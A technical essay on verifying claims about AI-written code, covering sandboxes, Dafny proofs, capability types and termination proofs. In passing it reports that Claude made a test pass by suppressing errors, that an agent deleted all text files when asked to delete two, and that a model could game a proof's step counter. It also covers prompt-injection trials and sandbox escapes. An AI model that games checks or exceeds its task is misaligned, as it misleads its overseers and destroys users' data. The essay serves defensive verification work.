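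A tool that settles a program's open choices can also break an information-flow claim. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may freely choose to output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs don't depend on the secret. A new version that always outputs the secret bit does nothing the original couldn't have done, yet it leaks the secret every time. Settling choices only removes possible runs, which can never break a safety property such as a claim about file access.

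Type checkers avoid comparing runs by enforcing a stricter rule on the program text. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this in Scala 3 with a type called `Classified` for secret data. An agent's code can transform the contents only with a function that cannot write a file, use the network or cause any other side effect, and the result is also `Classified`. The compiler accepts code that converts a secret to capital letters but rejects code that writes it to an ordinary file.

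The test used a software project with API keys and confidential documents, and tried to extract the secrets through planted malicious instructions and direct requests. With `Classified` in force, neither of two models revealed a secret in 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The restriction had little effect on task performance. On customer-service tasks, agents that wrote typed code did slightly better than agents with ordinary tools, and on a bug-fixing benchmark MiniMax solved 41.7% of the tasks instead of 43.3%. The guarantee rests more on the typing rules than on the trials, so the trusted base includes the Scala compiler, the library and the separate model that processes secret text. The code could still leak a secret through timing, for example by running longer when a secret bit is 1.

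### Claims that have no checkable form yet

The claim "This program does nothing harmful" doesn't fit any row of the table, for the reasons Dickson gave. Other claims sound more technical but depend on evidence outside the code. *Agentic Interpretation* (Mitchell and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a payment handler that uses one outside library to read a request and another to verify its signature. Whether the first library is safe depends partly on security notices that may appear after the handler is finished. The second may correctly verify every field it covers but not cover the recipient's account number. Mitchell and Wang propose that AI agents collect evidence for and against each such claim and grade it as absent, weak or strong. They haven't yet built or tested the system, which would produce an organised opinion rather than a certificate.

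Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, doubts that a better programming language could settle whether a specification is faithful, since that depends on the world outside the program. But a consumer can replace a vague claim such as "does nothing harmful" with narrow ones aimed at the harms it has in mind, such as "opens no file outside this folder, contacts no host except this one, and stops within a million steps." A program can meet all three conditions and still write incorrect data to the folder.

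### Stopping violations as they happen

A proof shows, before the program first runs, that the claim holds for every run. A sandbox blocks forbidden actions while the program runs, whatever the code contains, so it works without the producer's cooperation.

The operating system can act as a sandbox because programs depend on it to open files and make connections. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built such a sandbox for commands that AI agents run on a developer's computer. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a command may read. A supervising program handles decisions that depend on run-time values, such as the destination of a connection. All ten of their checks gave the result the policy required, including checks of forbidden reads, forbidden connections and excessive memory use.

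A program compiled to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, can't access anything outside its sandbox until the host explicitly grants access. But *WADE* (2026) points out that programs written in C or C++ still have their memory bugs when they run inside the sandbox. A bad write can't reach the host's memory, but it can still corrupt the program's own data and therefore its results.

Sandboxes can also limit running time. In Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, the host can give each run a budget of "fuel". Wasmtime's *Struct Config* explains that every operation consumes a fixed amount, so the same run always stops at the same point. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* describes a faster alternative based on periodic interruptions, which slows programs by around 10% but whose stopping point can vary from run to run. Ordinary timeouts are cruder. The sandbox in *Klear-CodeTest*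 (2025), built for running model-written code in bulk, kills any process that exceeds its time or memory limit. All of these methods guarantee that the program stops, but a program that exceeds its limit returns no answer.

### Testing a general property

A conventional test of a sorting function might check that the list 1, 3, 2 comes back as 1, 2, 3. Property-based testing replaces the example with a general statement, and a library generates inputs to search for a counterexample. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues use the property that, for any input list of whole numbers, no item in the output is larger than the next. This is close to a postcondition and can be incomplete in the same way, since a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

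Maaz and colleagues had Claude propose and test properties for over 100 popular Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports, and of the 50 they selected for review, 56% described real bugs. One bug was in NumPy, a library for numerical computing, where a function that should return only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. Some reports were mistaken because the property itself was wrong. For example, Claude reported that a function for the date of Easter didn't always return a Sunday, but the maintainers said this was intended, because the function supports more than one calendar. In another run, a test passed at first only because Claude had wrapped all of it in code that suppressed errors.

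Tests run the real executable, so they also check the compiler's output, and a failed test gives a specific input to investigate. But they cover only a sample of the possible inputs. Hypothesis, the library used in these experiments, tries 100 inputs by default. If a bug affects one generated input in a thousand, 100 independent inputs will miss it about 90% of the time. Random inputs will almost never trigger a fault that a hostile producer has tied to one 64-bit number.

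### Whether a sandbox makes proofs unnecessary

The choice between a proof and a sandbox mostly comes down to practical differences, though theory gives some support to the objection that a proof is wasted effort if a sandbox can block every forbidden action. Hamlen and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce every policy that an analysis of the program text can decide, and some that no such analysis can decide, such as "never writes to the boot sector of the disk". But their comparison requires the analysis to give the right verdict on every program. A producer that supplies a certificate needs a proof only for its own program, so undecidability matters much less.

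Speed is no longer a strong reason to prefer proofs for ordinary programs. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds when a command starts, and the Redis database ran as fast inside it as outside, within measurement noise. A sandbox slows programs more when it handles many small operations individually. Sandlock's supervisor raised the time for a short network exchange from 20 to 55 microseconds, and *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) reports that a WebAssembly runtime ran AI models 22% slower than native code. These delays hardly matter for a script that mostly waits for a web server, but they can matter a great deal for code that runs on every network packet.

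A better argument for proof is that a monitor can stop a program partway through its work. As Hamlen and colleagues note, a monitor may detect a violation arbitrarily late, and what the program has already done must then be undone. Suppose an agent writes a program that moves 10,000 customer records to a new database and emails each customer. If it exhausts its instruction budget after 6,000 records, the data is in two places and 6,000 emails have gone out. Sandlock can hold file changes in a separate layer and discard them if the run fails, but it can't recall network traffic. If a proof fails, there is nothing to undo because the program hasn't started.

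Some policies are also too fine-grained for a sandbox to enforce. Schneider observed in 2000 that policies written in terms of files, processes and other operating-system concepts often only approximate what people want, because those concepts are coarse. In a current example from Wang and Zheng, an agent allowed to connect to an AI provider's address may also be able to reach an attacker's service through that address. Sandlock can inspect the web requests themselves, but for encrypted traffic the confined program has to trust a certificate from the sandbox. A sandbox also cannot detect that `Pick` has returned the wrong item.

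A sandbox can protect a secret by withholding it. For example, Hamlen and colleagues describe a system that hides the existence of a file by leaving it out of every directory listing an untrusted program receives. Withholding the secret stops working when the program needs both the secret and the network. Sandlock can divide such a task into stages, so that one stage reads the private data and only another has network access, but it doesn't control what the first passes to the second.

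Finally, sandboxes have bugs. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reported that the Wasmtime team had found a significant set of vulnerabilities in three weeks with new AI tools. Crichton's *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-09* (2026) lists 12 advisories, including two critical flaws through which a program could escape the sandbox. A default installation was safe from both. Default protections blocked the first, according to Julia's *Wasmtime*, a notice for users of the Julia language. Julia's *Wasmtime with Winch compiler backend on aarch64 may allow a sandbox-escaping memory access* explains that the second affected only a compiler that users have to switch on. Still, a hostile producer needs only one such flaw, and AI tools now make flaws easier to find.

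Checkers have bugs too, and 9 of the 72 changes that Jia and colleagues studied were workarounds for bugs in the eBPF checker. This is a reason to use both a checker and a sandbox when the stakes are high, since bad code then has to get past two mechanisms that probably don't share a flaw. Odersky and colleagues recommend a sandbox around their own type-checked code because the type checker can't check outside commands that the code starts. One program can also use different methods for different claims. Rex, the alternative to eBPF that Jia and colleagues built, relies on the Rust compiler for memory safety and on a timer for termination, with extra machinery to release the kernel's resources when a program stops early.

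### A rule for choosing, and two examples

A sandbox is the right first choice when the bad event is visible from outside in a single run and stopping the program at that moment does no lasting damage. If either condition fails, or the sandbox would be too slow, the consumer should ask for a proof. Tests are worth running before anyone attempts a proof, because they take little effort and may reveal that the claim is false and so can't be proved. They are enough on their own only when mistakes do little harm and the producer has no motive to hide one.

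An agent might write a script to make small copies of 2,000 holiday photographs. The main danger is that the script overwrites the originals or touches other files. A sandbox can prevent this because the operating system handles every attempt to write a file. The sandbox only needs to give the script read access to the photographs, write access to an empty folder, no network and a ten-minute limit. If the operating system kills the script halfway, the owner can delete the copies and start again. A few test images will show whether the copies look right. Specifying a proof would take longer than running the script.

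Now suppose a company wants a program that reads its customers' bank transactions each night and sends the daily total to an outside accounting service. A sandbox can restrict the connection to that one service, but it can't tell a total from a customer's account number with the digits rearranged. The program needs the secret data and the network together, so the company should require an information-flow proof, or a type checker that enforces a stricter rule. Plain noninterference is too strong, because the total itself depends on the secrets. The claim has to permit that one disclosure:

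> Any two runs with the same public inputs and the same daily total send the same messages.

The company should keep the sandbox as a second barrier. It should also test the arithmetic or prove it correct separately, because the claim would hold even for a program that always sends zero. It also has to decide how to handle days when only one customer makes a transaction, since the total then reveals that customer's exact payment. A rule that the program sends nothing unless the total includes at least 20 customers would prevent this, but someone has to think of the rule and add it to the claim.

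## Writing and checking a claim about file access

A company asks a model for a web-server function that saves the reports its staff upload. The function receives a file's contents and a name the uploader chose, and the company wants every file saved in the folder /srv/reports. If the function uses the name without checking it, an attacker can make the function write somewhere else, for example over /etc/passwd, where Unix systems list their user accounts. This attack is called path traversal.

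### Three versions of the claim

The company could write its claim in at least three ways:

- **No dots:** the uploaded name doesn't contain "..".
- **Prefix:** the full path, once normalised, starts with /srv/reports/.
- **Opened file:** whenever the function opens a file, that file lies in /srv/reports at that moment.

Normalising a path means removing each ".." together with the folder name before it. The name "../../etc/passwd" gives the full path /srv/reports/../../etc/passwd, which normalises to /etc/passwd, a path that all three claims forbid.

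The name "/etc/passwd" is an absolute path with no dots. Whether it does harm depends on how the function joins the folder and the name. Python's `os.path.join` discards the folder if the name begins with a slash, so a function that uses it would write to /etc/passwd. That write would violate the prefix claim but not the no-dots claim.

A symbolic link is a small file that points to another path, and the operating system follows it automatically. If /srv/reports contains a link called `latest` that points to /etc/passwd, the name "latest" satisfies both the no-dots claim and the prefix claim. An attacker may not need an account on the server to create the link. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) explains that an attacker can get a program that unpacks archives to extract a link first and then a file whose path goes through it. Corgea's *File Browser* describes a web file manager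 of the same name that confined each user to a folder and blocked "../" but followed links to files outside the folder.

The function could resolve all links first and then compare the result with /srv/reports/. That stops a link that is already there, but an attacker who can change the folder could still replace `latest`, an ordinary file when the function checks it, with a link to /etc/passwd before the function opens it. A Go library for joining paths has an older function with this problem, which returns a checked path as a string for the caller to open later. The library's own documentation, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, calls that function "fundamentally unsafe" for this reason.

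| Uploaded name | No dots | Prefix | Opened file |
|---|---|---|---|
| ../../etc/passwd | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| /etc/passwd | Gets past if joining discards the folder | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| latest, a link to /etc/passwd | Gets past | Gets past unless the check resolves links | Forbidden |
| latest, swapped for a link after the check | Gets past | Gets past | Forbidden |

The prefix claim is also easy to get slightly wrong. The prefix must end in a slash, as *Avoid path traversal by utilizing Go os.Root* points out. Without it, "../reports_secret/pay.csv" would pass, because /srv/reports_secret also starts with /srv/reports. The function must also open the normalised path, not the original. Suppose `logs` is a link to /etc/ssh. The name "logs/../passwd" normalises to /srv/reports/passwd, but a Unix system given the original path follows the link first, goes up one folder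 from /etc/ssh, and opens /etc/passwd. The no-dots claim is also too strict, since it forbids harmless names like "sales..final.csv".

### Combining the check with the opening

The no-dots and prefix claims are about strings, which a verifier handles well. The opened-file claim is about the state of the file system, which other programs can change between any two steps of this one, so checking the path and then opening the file separately can't establish it. The operating system has to look up the name, check it and open the file as one operation, and the program must then use the open file without going back to the path. This works because, as Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* explains, an open file's descriptor keeps referring to the same file whatever happens to the path afterwards.

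Version 1.24 of the Go language added a type for this purpose, `os.Root`. The program opens /srv/reports once and then uses the resulting object to create or open files inside it. Neil explains that the object allows ".." and links as long as they don't lead out of the folder. The Linux system call `openat2` can do something similar if the program sets a particular flag. The older `openat` also opens files relative to a folder, but according to Go's design proposal, by default it accepts absolute paths, ".." and links that lead outside.

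Even `os.Root` leaves some gaps. It follows bind mounts, which make one folder appear inside another, because only an administrator can create them. When Go code runs on Node.js, the swapped-link attack works again because Node.js lacks the system calls needed to prevent it. According to comments in Go's source code, operations that change a file's permissions, owner or timestamps on Unix are also open to a race. If somebody renames /srv/reports to /srv/old, the `os.Root` object still refers to the same folder at its new location, so the claim should refer to "the folder that was at /srv/reports when the program started."

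A hard link is a second name for the same file, with no target to resolve, so one file can be in both /srv/reports and a private folder. As worded, the opened-file claim permits writing to that file, although the company probably wouldn't allow it. An advisory listed by CIRCL in March 2026 concerns this problem in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Hard links could bypass its checks that files belonged to the agent's workspace, and OpenClaw now rejects them.

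### Routing every effect through an interface

A program may open files in hundreds of places, and nobody wants to write a separate claim for each. The usual method is to route all outside effects through an effectful interface, attach a precondition to each function in it, and have the checker prove that precondition wherever the program calls the function. For the upload function in Dafny, this could look as follows:

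```dafny
predicate PlainName(s: string)
{ s != "" && s != "." && s != ".." && '/' !in s }

method {:extern} WriteReport(name: string, data: seq<bv8>)
  requires PlainName(name)

method Save(name: string, data: seq<bv8>) returns (ok: bool)
{ ok := PlainName(name);
  if ok { WriteReport(name, data); } }
```

The company writes `PlainName` and `WriteReport`, and the model writes `Save`. `WriteReport` stores the data under the given name in /srv/reports. It is marked `extern`, which means its body is written in a language other than Dafny. A name without slashes that is neither "." nor ".." can't lead out of the folder by itself, so the precondition implies the prefix claim.

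At the call inside `Save`, Dafny has to prove that `PlainName(name)` holds, which follows immediately because the program has just tested it. If the model had left out the test, Dafny would have to prove that every possible string is a plain name. Since "../../etc/passwd" is not one, Dafny would reject the function.

The method is sound if the interface keeps the following promise:

> For every function f in the interface and every argument x that satisfies f's precondition, running f on x never violates the policy.

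The program can affect the outside world only by calling the interface, so only such a call could violate the policy. Dafny has proved the precondition of every call, and by the promise, a call whose precondition holds can't violate the policy. So no run of the program can violate it.

This argument depends on two things that Dafny doesn't prove. First, the program must have no other way to access files, so the company has to reject code that declares its own external functions. Second, the body of `WriteReport` must satisfy its contract. If the body just joins two strings and opens the result, the name `latest` satisfies `PlainName` even when it is a link to /etc/passwd, and the data is written there. If the body uses something like `os.Root`, the opened-file claim holds, apart from the gaps already described. Dafny's proof is the same in both cases, so the company gains much more from forty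 carefully written lines implementing the interface than from a cleverer precondition.

### Proof-carrying code completions

In *Proof-Carrying Code Completions*, Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024) combined this method with a language model. In one of their motivating examples, from 2023, GitHub Copilot completed a function meant to load a user's public encryption key, but the code it wrote returned the private key. They wanted the model's provider, which has plenty of computing power, to supply a proof of safety that a user with an ordinary laptop could check.

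This approach has three expected difficulties. Most users can't write formal logic, so the user picks a safety property from a list once and reuses it for every request. Models have seen little Dafny, but safety proofs for the same property look much alike across programs, so a few examples should help models write them. Finally, a completion is often only a fragment of a program, but with preconditions on the interface, Dafny can check each call separately, even if other calls fail or the function is unfinished.

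The process has five steps:

1. The user describes the task and selects safety properties.
2. A component called the verification condition generator turns those properties into preconditions on the interface.
3. The model receives the task, the interface with its preconditions, and five worked examples that first choose the interface functions and then write the code.
4. Dafny checks the result.
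5. If the check fails, the model receives the error messages, linked to the lines that caused them, and tries again, up to a limit of five attempts.

The model is untrusted throughout. The trusted base includes the interface, the condition generator and the verifier.

The prototype covered file operations only. Its interface had seven functions (`Open`, `Join`, `Read`, `Write`, `Copy`, `Flush` and `Seek`), and its properties could forbid path traversal, access to sensitive files or the home directory, invalid characters, reserved names and invalid file extensions. Kamran and colleagues had not yet implemented the condition generator, so they wrote the preconditions by hand.

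The prototype was tested on one task in August 2024. GPT-4 had to write a function that takes a file name and builds a full path in /home/user/documents/. Without the framework, GPT-4 wrote Python code that joined the folder and the name with no check, so a name containing "../" could produce a path outside the folder. With the framework and properties forbidding path traversal, empty strings and invalid characters, it wrote a Dafny function that passed verification on the first attempt. The request used about 3,350 tokens and cost around 11 cents.

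This was a feasibility demonstration, and the comparison with Python was uneven because only the Dafny prompt mentioned safety. The verified function also does less than its description might suggest, since it calls `Join`, which builds a string and opens no file. Dafny therefore checked a property of the path's text, and a symbolic link in the documents folder would be just as dangerous as before.

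Conditions written by hand can contain mistakes. `Join` has eleven preconditions, and one of them, as printed in the paper, requires the file name to have an absolute path. A function that extends a folder path seems to need the opposite. This may only be a misprint or a badly chosen name, but anyone who approves such a list has to notice it and check.

### Passing the duty to the caller

GPT-4's function does not check the file name. Instead, it meets the policy with four preconditions of its own, which require the name to be non-empty, valid, of acceptable length and free of dangerous patterns. These imply the preconditions of `Join`. The prompt had told the model to write code with preconditions that would satisfy those of the interface.

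The same trick would work for the upload function:

```dafny
method Save(name: string, data: seq<bv8>)
  requires PlainName(name)
{ WriteReport(name, data); }
```

Dafny also accepts this version, but the earlier `Save` is safe for every name, while this one is safe only if the caller has already checked the name. If the caller is also verified Dafny code, Dafny enforces that check and the guarantee still holds. But an ordinary web server can call `Save` without checking the name. Preconditions produce no machine instructions, so the compiled function would then pass "../../etc/passwd" straight to `WriteReport`, much as the unverified Python code would have done.

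Preconditions are reasonable inside a program, where they avoid repeated tests. At the boundary with unverified code, the company should specify the function's whole signature, including its preconditions, and reject any preconditions that the model adds. The model must then write a run-time test and the code that handles its failure.

Kamran and colleagues did check that the added preconditions don't contradict each other, since contradictory preconditions would have the same effect as `requires false`. They put `assert false` into the body, which Dafny can prove only if execution never reaches it. A rejection therefore shows that at least one input satisfies the preconditions, or at least that Dafny can't rule one out. The test wouldn't detect subtler forms of vacuous claim, such as a precondition that only a single file name satisfies.

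### Proofs about an agent's own actions

In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer extends the idea from code completions to agents that act through tools. The agent writes its whole plan as a small program, and a verifier checks that program against preconditions and postconditions on the tools before anything runs. According to AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a summary of a later talk, Meijer saw Claude Code make a file disappear while he was preparing the slides.

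In Meijer's example, a user asks an agent to delete foo.txt and bar.txt. The deletion tool accepts patterns, so the agent deletes "*.txt" because it is shorter. If the plan's postcondition only requires that the two files are gone, this plan is correct, even though it destroys all other text files. Meijer's remedy is to add a frame condition, which specifies what must stay the same. For the deletion tool, it requires that files that don't match the pattern remain.

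A postcondition stating that foo.txt and bar.txt are gone isn't enough, because a plan that deletes all text files would satisfy it too. The plan also needs a frame condition stating that every other file still exists at the end. With an effectful interface, a simpler solution is to give the deletion tool a precondition that permits only the names foo.txt and bar.txt. The verifier then rejects the call that passes "*.txt".

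The upload function has the same weakness. All three versions of the claim allow `Save` to overwrite a colleague's earlier report, since that file is in the right folder. If the company wants to prevent this, `WriteReport` should refuse file names already in use.

### Recording permissions in types

Proving preconditions requires a verifier like Dafny, which few production systems use. A type checker can prove less but needs much less annotation. In an effect system, a function's type records what the function may do as well as what it takes and returns. In Haskell, for example, the type shows whether a function may perform input and output. This can support the claim "this function opens no file" but not "this function opens files only in /srv/reports."

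Capabilities provide the finer distinction. A capability is an unforgeable value that grants access to one resource, so a function that never receives the capability for a folder can't use that folder. The idea dates from operating systems of the 1960s. Applying it to file systems requires some care. Fuchsia's *Dot Dot Considered Harmful* explains that a program with a handle to one folder can ask for ".." to get a handle to the parent, and by repeating this it can reach the entire file system.

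The Scala 3 system from Odersky and colleagues, which protected secrets with its `Classified` type, also tracks file capabilities in types. In their framework, TACIT, an agent's code to save a report would look roughly like this:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/srv/reports") { fs =>
  fs.access(name).write(data)
}
```

The capability `fs` exists only inside the braces. A function that uses it has a type that mentions `fs`, such as `String ->{fs} Unit`, while a function of type `String -> Unit` uses no capabilities. If the agent tries to return a function that would use `fs` to write files later, the compiler rejects the code before it runs because the function's type mentions `fs`.

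The compiler doesn't check the path. If `name` is "../../etc/passwd", the code compiles, and the library throws an exception when it runs. The type checker therefore proves that all file access goes through the library, but the claim about the folder depends on a run-time test inside the library. Whether links or races can defeat that test depends on how the library opens files. The folder is also a string that the agent's code supplies, and the compiler would accept "/". A consumer therefore has to restrict that value separately, or give the agent a ready-made capability for one folder, as Odersky and colleagues do in an example about comparing contracts.

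Models seem to handle the types well. In simulated customer-service tasks with three models, between 0.3% and 7.9% of generated snippets needed another attempt after a compiler error, and one or two more attempts were usually enough. The extra checking is also quick. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that it took less than 15% of total compilation time for Scala's standard library.

On AgentDojo, a collection of tasks with planted malicious instructions, TACIT stopped all but one of 1,926 attacks across two models. The exception was harmless because the agent booked the right hotel and only quoted a review containing the attacker's text. TACIT's restrictions may make agents less useful, though. With OpenAI's o4-mini, agents completed 53% of the office tasks under TACIT and 81% under CaMeL, a rival system that tracks data while the program runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two systems were about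 equal on those tasks and TACIT did far better on travel bookings, so the results don't favour either system overall.

*Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) makes such types more expressive by grouping capabilities by kind, so that a type can exclude a whole kind of effect without listing individual capabilities. With a suitable kind for files, a company could require a type that lets a plug-in use anything it is given except file access. The paper's soundness proof, checked in Lean, covers a small formal version of the language, not the Scala compiler itself.

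### Scanning packages for permissions

Most software consists largely of packages that other people wrote, in languages without capability types. A permission scanner examines such packages as they are. Google's *Capslock* (2023) introduced a scanner of the same name for Go. The tool works out which functions call which others and reports every chain of calls from a package to a privileged operation in the standard library, such as opening a file or a network connection.

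A scan that finds no file access and nothing it couldn't analyse is good evidence for the claim "this package opens no file." A report of file access is much less informative. Google's *Caveats* explains that Capslock assumes every block of code might run. If a function reads a file only when one of its arguments is true, Capslock reports file access even for callers that always pass false. Because it doesn't track argument values, Capslock also can't distinguish a package that writes only to /srv/reports from one that writes anywhere.

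The results can be hard to use. On deps.dev, a Google site about open-source packages, Capslock's results for one 2024 version of Go's library for handling text list 65 direct and 15 indirect findings of file access, 56 direct and 45 indirect findings of network access, and 429 call paths that Capslock couldn't analyse. Few people would expect a text library to need the network. One tool warns developers when a package gains new capabilities. Its documentation on pkg.go.dev advises most projects to ignore the "noisy" ones, and the sample settings there switch off warnings about files and network connections, which a consumer with a claim about file access would want most.

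Comparing two versions of a package is probably the better use of a scanner. If a new release of a text library starts running other programs, somebody should look at it, even if the scanner's list for the old version was noisy.

*Auditing Rust Crates Effectively* (Zoghbi, Thien and colleagues, 2026) presents Cargo Scan, a tool for Rust that relies on a human reviewer. It finds each place where a package does something potentially dangerous, and the reviewer marks each one as safe, unsafe or "caller-checked". The last label means that safety depends on how other code calls the function, so Cargo Scan then prompts the reviewer to assess every caller. This label is the manual counterpart of the preconditions that GPT-4 added to its function, but Cargo Scan also tracks which callers have become responsible for safety.

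A 2021 vulnerability in the Rust package rust-embed shows why that matters. The package was supposed to read files only from a folder the developer chose. The function that read the files left path checking to its caller, which was in a different package and didn't check paths properly in debug mode. A reviewer who looked at either package alone could easily have missed the problem.

Zoghbi and colleagues scanned the 10,000 most downloaded Rust packages. They found no dangerous operations in 3,434 of them, while 3% of the packages contained about 85% of all such operations. For this count, they scanned each package separately, so a package with a clean result may still call another one that opens files. They also audited the web library hyper and the packages it uses. On average, 30.8% of the dangerous operations were caller-checked, and reviewers had to read 13.1% of a package's code.

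### Reflection and native code

Reflection and native code can defeat all of these methods. Reflection lets a program choose which function to call while it runs, for example by looking it up by a name stored in a string, so analyzing the program's text may not reveal which function it calls. Native code, typically a library written in C, is not in the language that the checker can analyze.

Scala's safe mode, which TACIT uses for everything an agent writes, bans reflection and unchecked type conversions. Library authors can exempt a module by marking it as assumed safe, but they are then responsible for showing that it is. The guarantee also depends on which outside commands the agent may start. Capslock allows reflection, C and assembly code but reports each as a capability, and a consumer should assume that code with such a capability may do anything. It doesn't warn about data races,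 in which two parts of a Go program change the same variable at the same time, although these can also make a program call arbitrary functions. Cargo Scan flags each call into native code for a person to judge. It doesn't yet examine the effects of build scripts, which run on the developer's machine when the package is compiled.

A Dafny proof assumes that the native code behind the interface behaves correctly. Recent evidence suggests that such code deserves suspicion. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) used AI agents to audit popular Rust packages, most of which wrap C or C++ libraries in an interface that Rust's type system treats as safe. Miri, the usual tool for confirming such bugs, can't run programs that execute C, so the audits used a different tool to confirm nine violations of Rust's memory rules in such programs, across five packages. Such a violation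 can invalidate whatever the type checker has established about the rest of the program.

Suppose the upload function also passes each report to a C library that draws a preview. An attacker who uploads a file that exploits a bug in that library could open any file the server can, even though the proof about `Save` is still valid. The company should run the preview step in a separate process, with a sandbox that lets it read only the uploaded file and write only the preview image.

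## Writing and checking a claim about running time

The company with the upload function also wants to know whether a report lists the same invoice number twice. A model writes a function that compares every pair of numbers. A list of n numbers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a report with 1,000 numbers takes 499,500 comparisons. The model could deliver any of these claims with the function:

- **Termination:** it finishes on every list.
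- **Step bound:** it makes at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons on a list of n numbers.
- **Order of growth:** its running time is O(n²).
- **Deadline:** it finishes within 50 milliseconds on a list of 1,000 numbers, on a particular chip.

Claims about running time differ greatly in what they rule out. A loop that counts down from 2⁶⁴ to zero terminates, but at a billion iterations per second it takes about 585 years. A claim about order of growth, or "big-O", also allows very long runs. "The running time is O(n²)" means that there are constants c and n₀ such that the function takes at most c·n² steps whenever n is at least n₀. The claim doesn't limit c or n₀, so a function that waits a hundred years before its first comparison can still be O(n²). No finite set of runs can refute the claim, because a larger c would always fit them. Order of growth is therefore not a safety property, and neither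 is termination. A step bound or a deadline is a safety property, because a single run that exceeds it refutes the claim.

A termination proof needs a quantity that shrinks with each iteration. Proving a step bound requires a definition of a step and an invariant about the number of steps so far. The order of growth then follows from the step bound with a little arithmetic (here, c = ½ and n₀ = 1). Proving that the program meets a deadline requires a limit for every loop, plus a model of the hardware and of whatever may interrupt the program.

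### Termination measures

A termination measure, or ranking function, assigns a whole number to each state of a loop. The number must not be negative when an iteration starts, and every iteration must make it smaller. It can't shrink forever, so the loop ends. For a loop that runs while i < n and adds 1 to i each time, n − i is a suitable measure, and Dafny usually guesses it without help. A programmer can turn off the termination check by writing `decreases *`, so a consumer who wants the termination claim has to reject code that contains this clause.

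Some loops need a cleverer measure. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, discuss this one:

```c
while (x > 0) { x = x - y; y = y + 1; }
```

From x = 5 and y = −3, x takes the values 8, 10, 11, 11, 10, 8, 5, 1 and −4, so the loop ends after nine iterations. Because x rises at first, it can't serve as the measure, and Li and colleagues show that no formula of the form ax + by + c can either. A pair of numbers works. Its first component is 1 − y while y ≤ 0 and 0 afterwards, and its second component is x. Pairs compare like words in a dictionary, so a smaller first component makes the pair smaller whatever happens to x. The first component shrinks until y is positive, and after that x shrinks. (This ignores integer overflow, which needs a separate proof.)

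A single-number measure can also give a step bound. If it starts at K or less, is at least 1 whenever an iteration begins, and falls by at least 1 each iteration, the loop runs at most K times. *CrossCheck I* (Dall'Olio, 2026) proves this rule in Lean. The pair doesn't directly give such a bound. In the example it starts at (4, 5), and those two numbers don't show that the loop will run nine times.

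Language models have become good at finding measures when a verifier checks them. In Li and colleagues' system, the model fills marked gaps in a C program with a measure and assertions about it, and receives the error messages if verification fails. A separate check confirms that the model hasn't altered the program, since the model could otherwise prove that an easier program terminates. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the system found verified measures for 333 of 358 programs, 22 more than the winner of the termination category in the 2026 software-verification competition. But all of the programs terminate, and the method handles one loop at a time.

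A model's bare verdict on termination is usually right, but it leaves the consumer with nothing to check. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested several 2025 models on 2,328 C programs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the programs almost as well as the best verification tools. When these two models answered that a program could run forever, they also had to describe an endless run. Where that answer was correct, a validator accepted only about 41% of their descriptions. The test required no proof for the answer "terminates".

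### Counting steps with a proof-only variable

To prove a step bound, the usual method is to add a counter to the program and prove something about its final value. In Dafny the counter can be a `ghost` variable, which exists only for the proof and which the compiler leaves out of the executable. The duplicate finder then looks like this:

```dafny
method HasDuplicate(a: array<int>)
  returns (dup: bool, ghost steps: nat)
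  ensures 2 * steps == a.Length * (a.Length - 1)
{
  dup := false; steps := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant 2 * steps == i * (i - 1)
  {
    var j := 0;
    while j < i
      invariant 0 <= j <= i
      invariant 2 * steps == i * (i - 1) + 2 * j
    {
      steps := steps + 1;
      if a[i] == a[j] { dup := true; }
      j := j + 1;
    }
    i := i + 1;
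  }
}
```

The function compares each item with all the items before it. The inner invariant says that when the function is about to compare item i with item j, it has already made i(i − 1)/2 + j comparisons. (The code doubles both sides to avoid dividing whole numbers.) The proof goes as follows:

1. At the start, i and `steps` are both 0, so the outer invariant holds.
2. When the inner loop begins, j is 0, and the inner invariant is the same equation as the outer one.
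3. Each comparison adds 1 to `steps` and 1 to j, so both sides of the inner invariant rise by 2.
4. The inner loop ends with j = i. Then 2·`steps` = i(i − 1) + 2i = (i + 1)i, which is the outer invariant for the next value of i.
5. The outer loop ends with i = n, so 2·`steps` = n(n − 1).

A version that stopped at the first match would need `<=` instead of `==` in the postcondition. The postcondition doesn't mention `dup`, so a function that always returned "no duplicates" could also satisfy it.

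Dafny doesn't force the counter to match the amount of work done. If the model moved the line `steps := steps + 1` from the inner loop to the outer one, it could prove that the function takes exactly n steps. The consumer therefore has to control what counts as a step. One way is to provide an interface like the one for files, so that the model's code can compare two invoice numbers only by calling a function whose contract adds 1 to the counter. Even then, the code could do any amount of other work between comparisons without increasing the counter. If the company cares about total time, it should have a tool insert a counter increment at every loop iteration and every call.

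Lean users face the same choice. *CSLib* (2026), a computer-science library for Lean, defines a type that holds a value together with the time spent computing it. A function named `tick` adds to that time, and anything the author doesn't mark with a tick adds no time. The library includes a proof, with ticks on comparisons, that merge sort needs at most n⌈log₂ n⌉ comparisons. For 1,000 invoice numbers, that is at most 10,000. Another 999 comparisons between neighbours in the sorted list would find any duplicates, so the company might ask the model for this algorithm instead.

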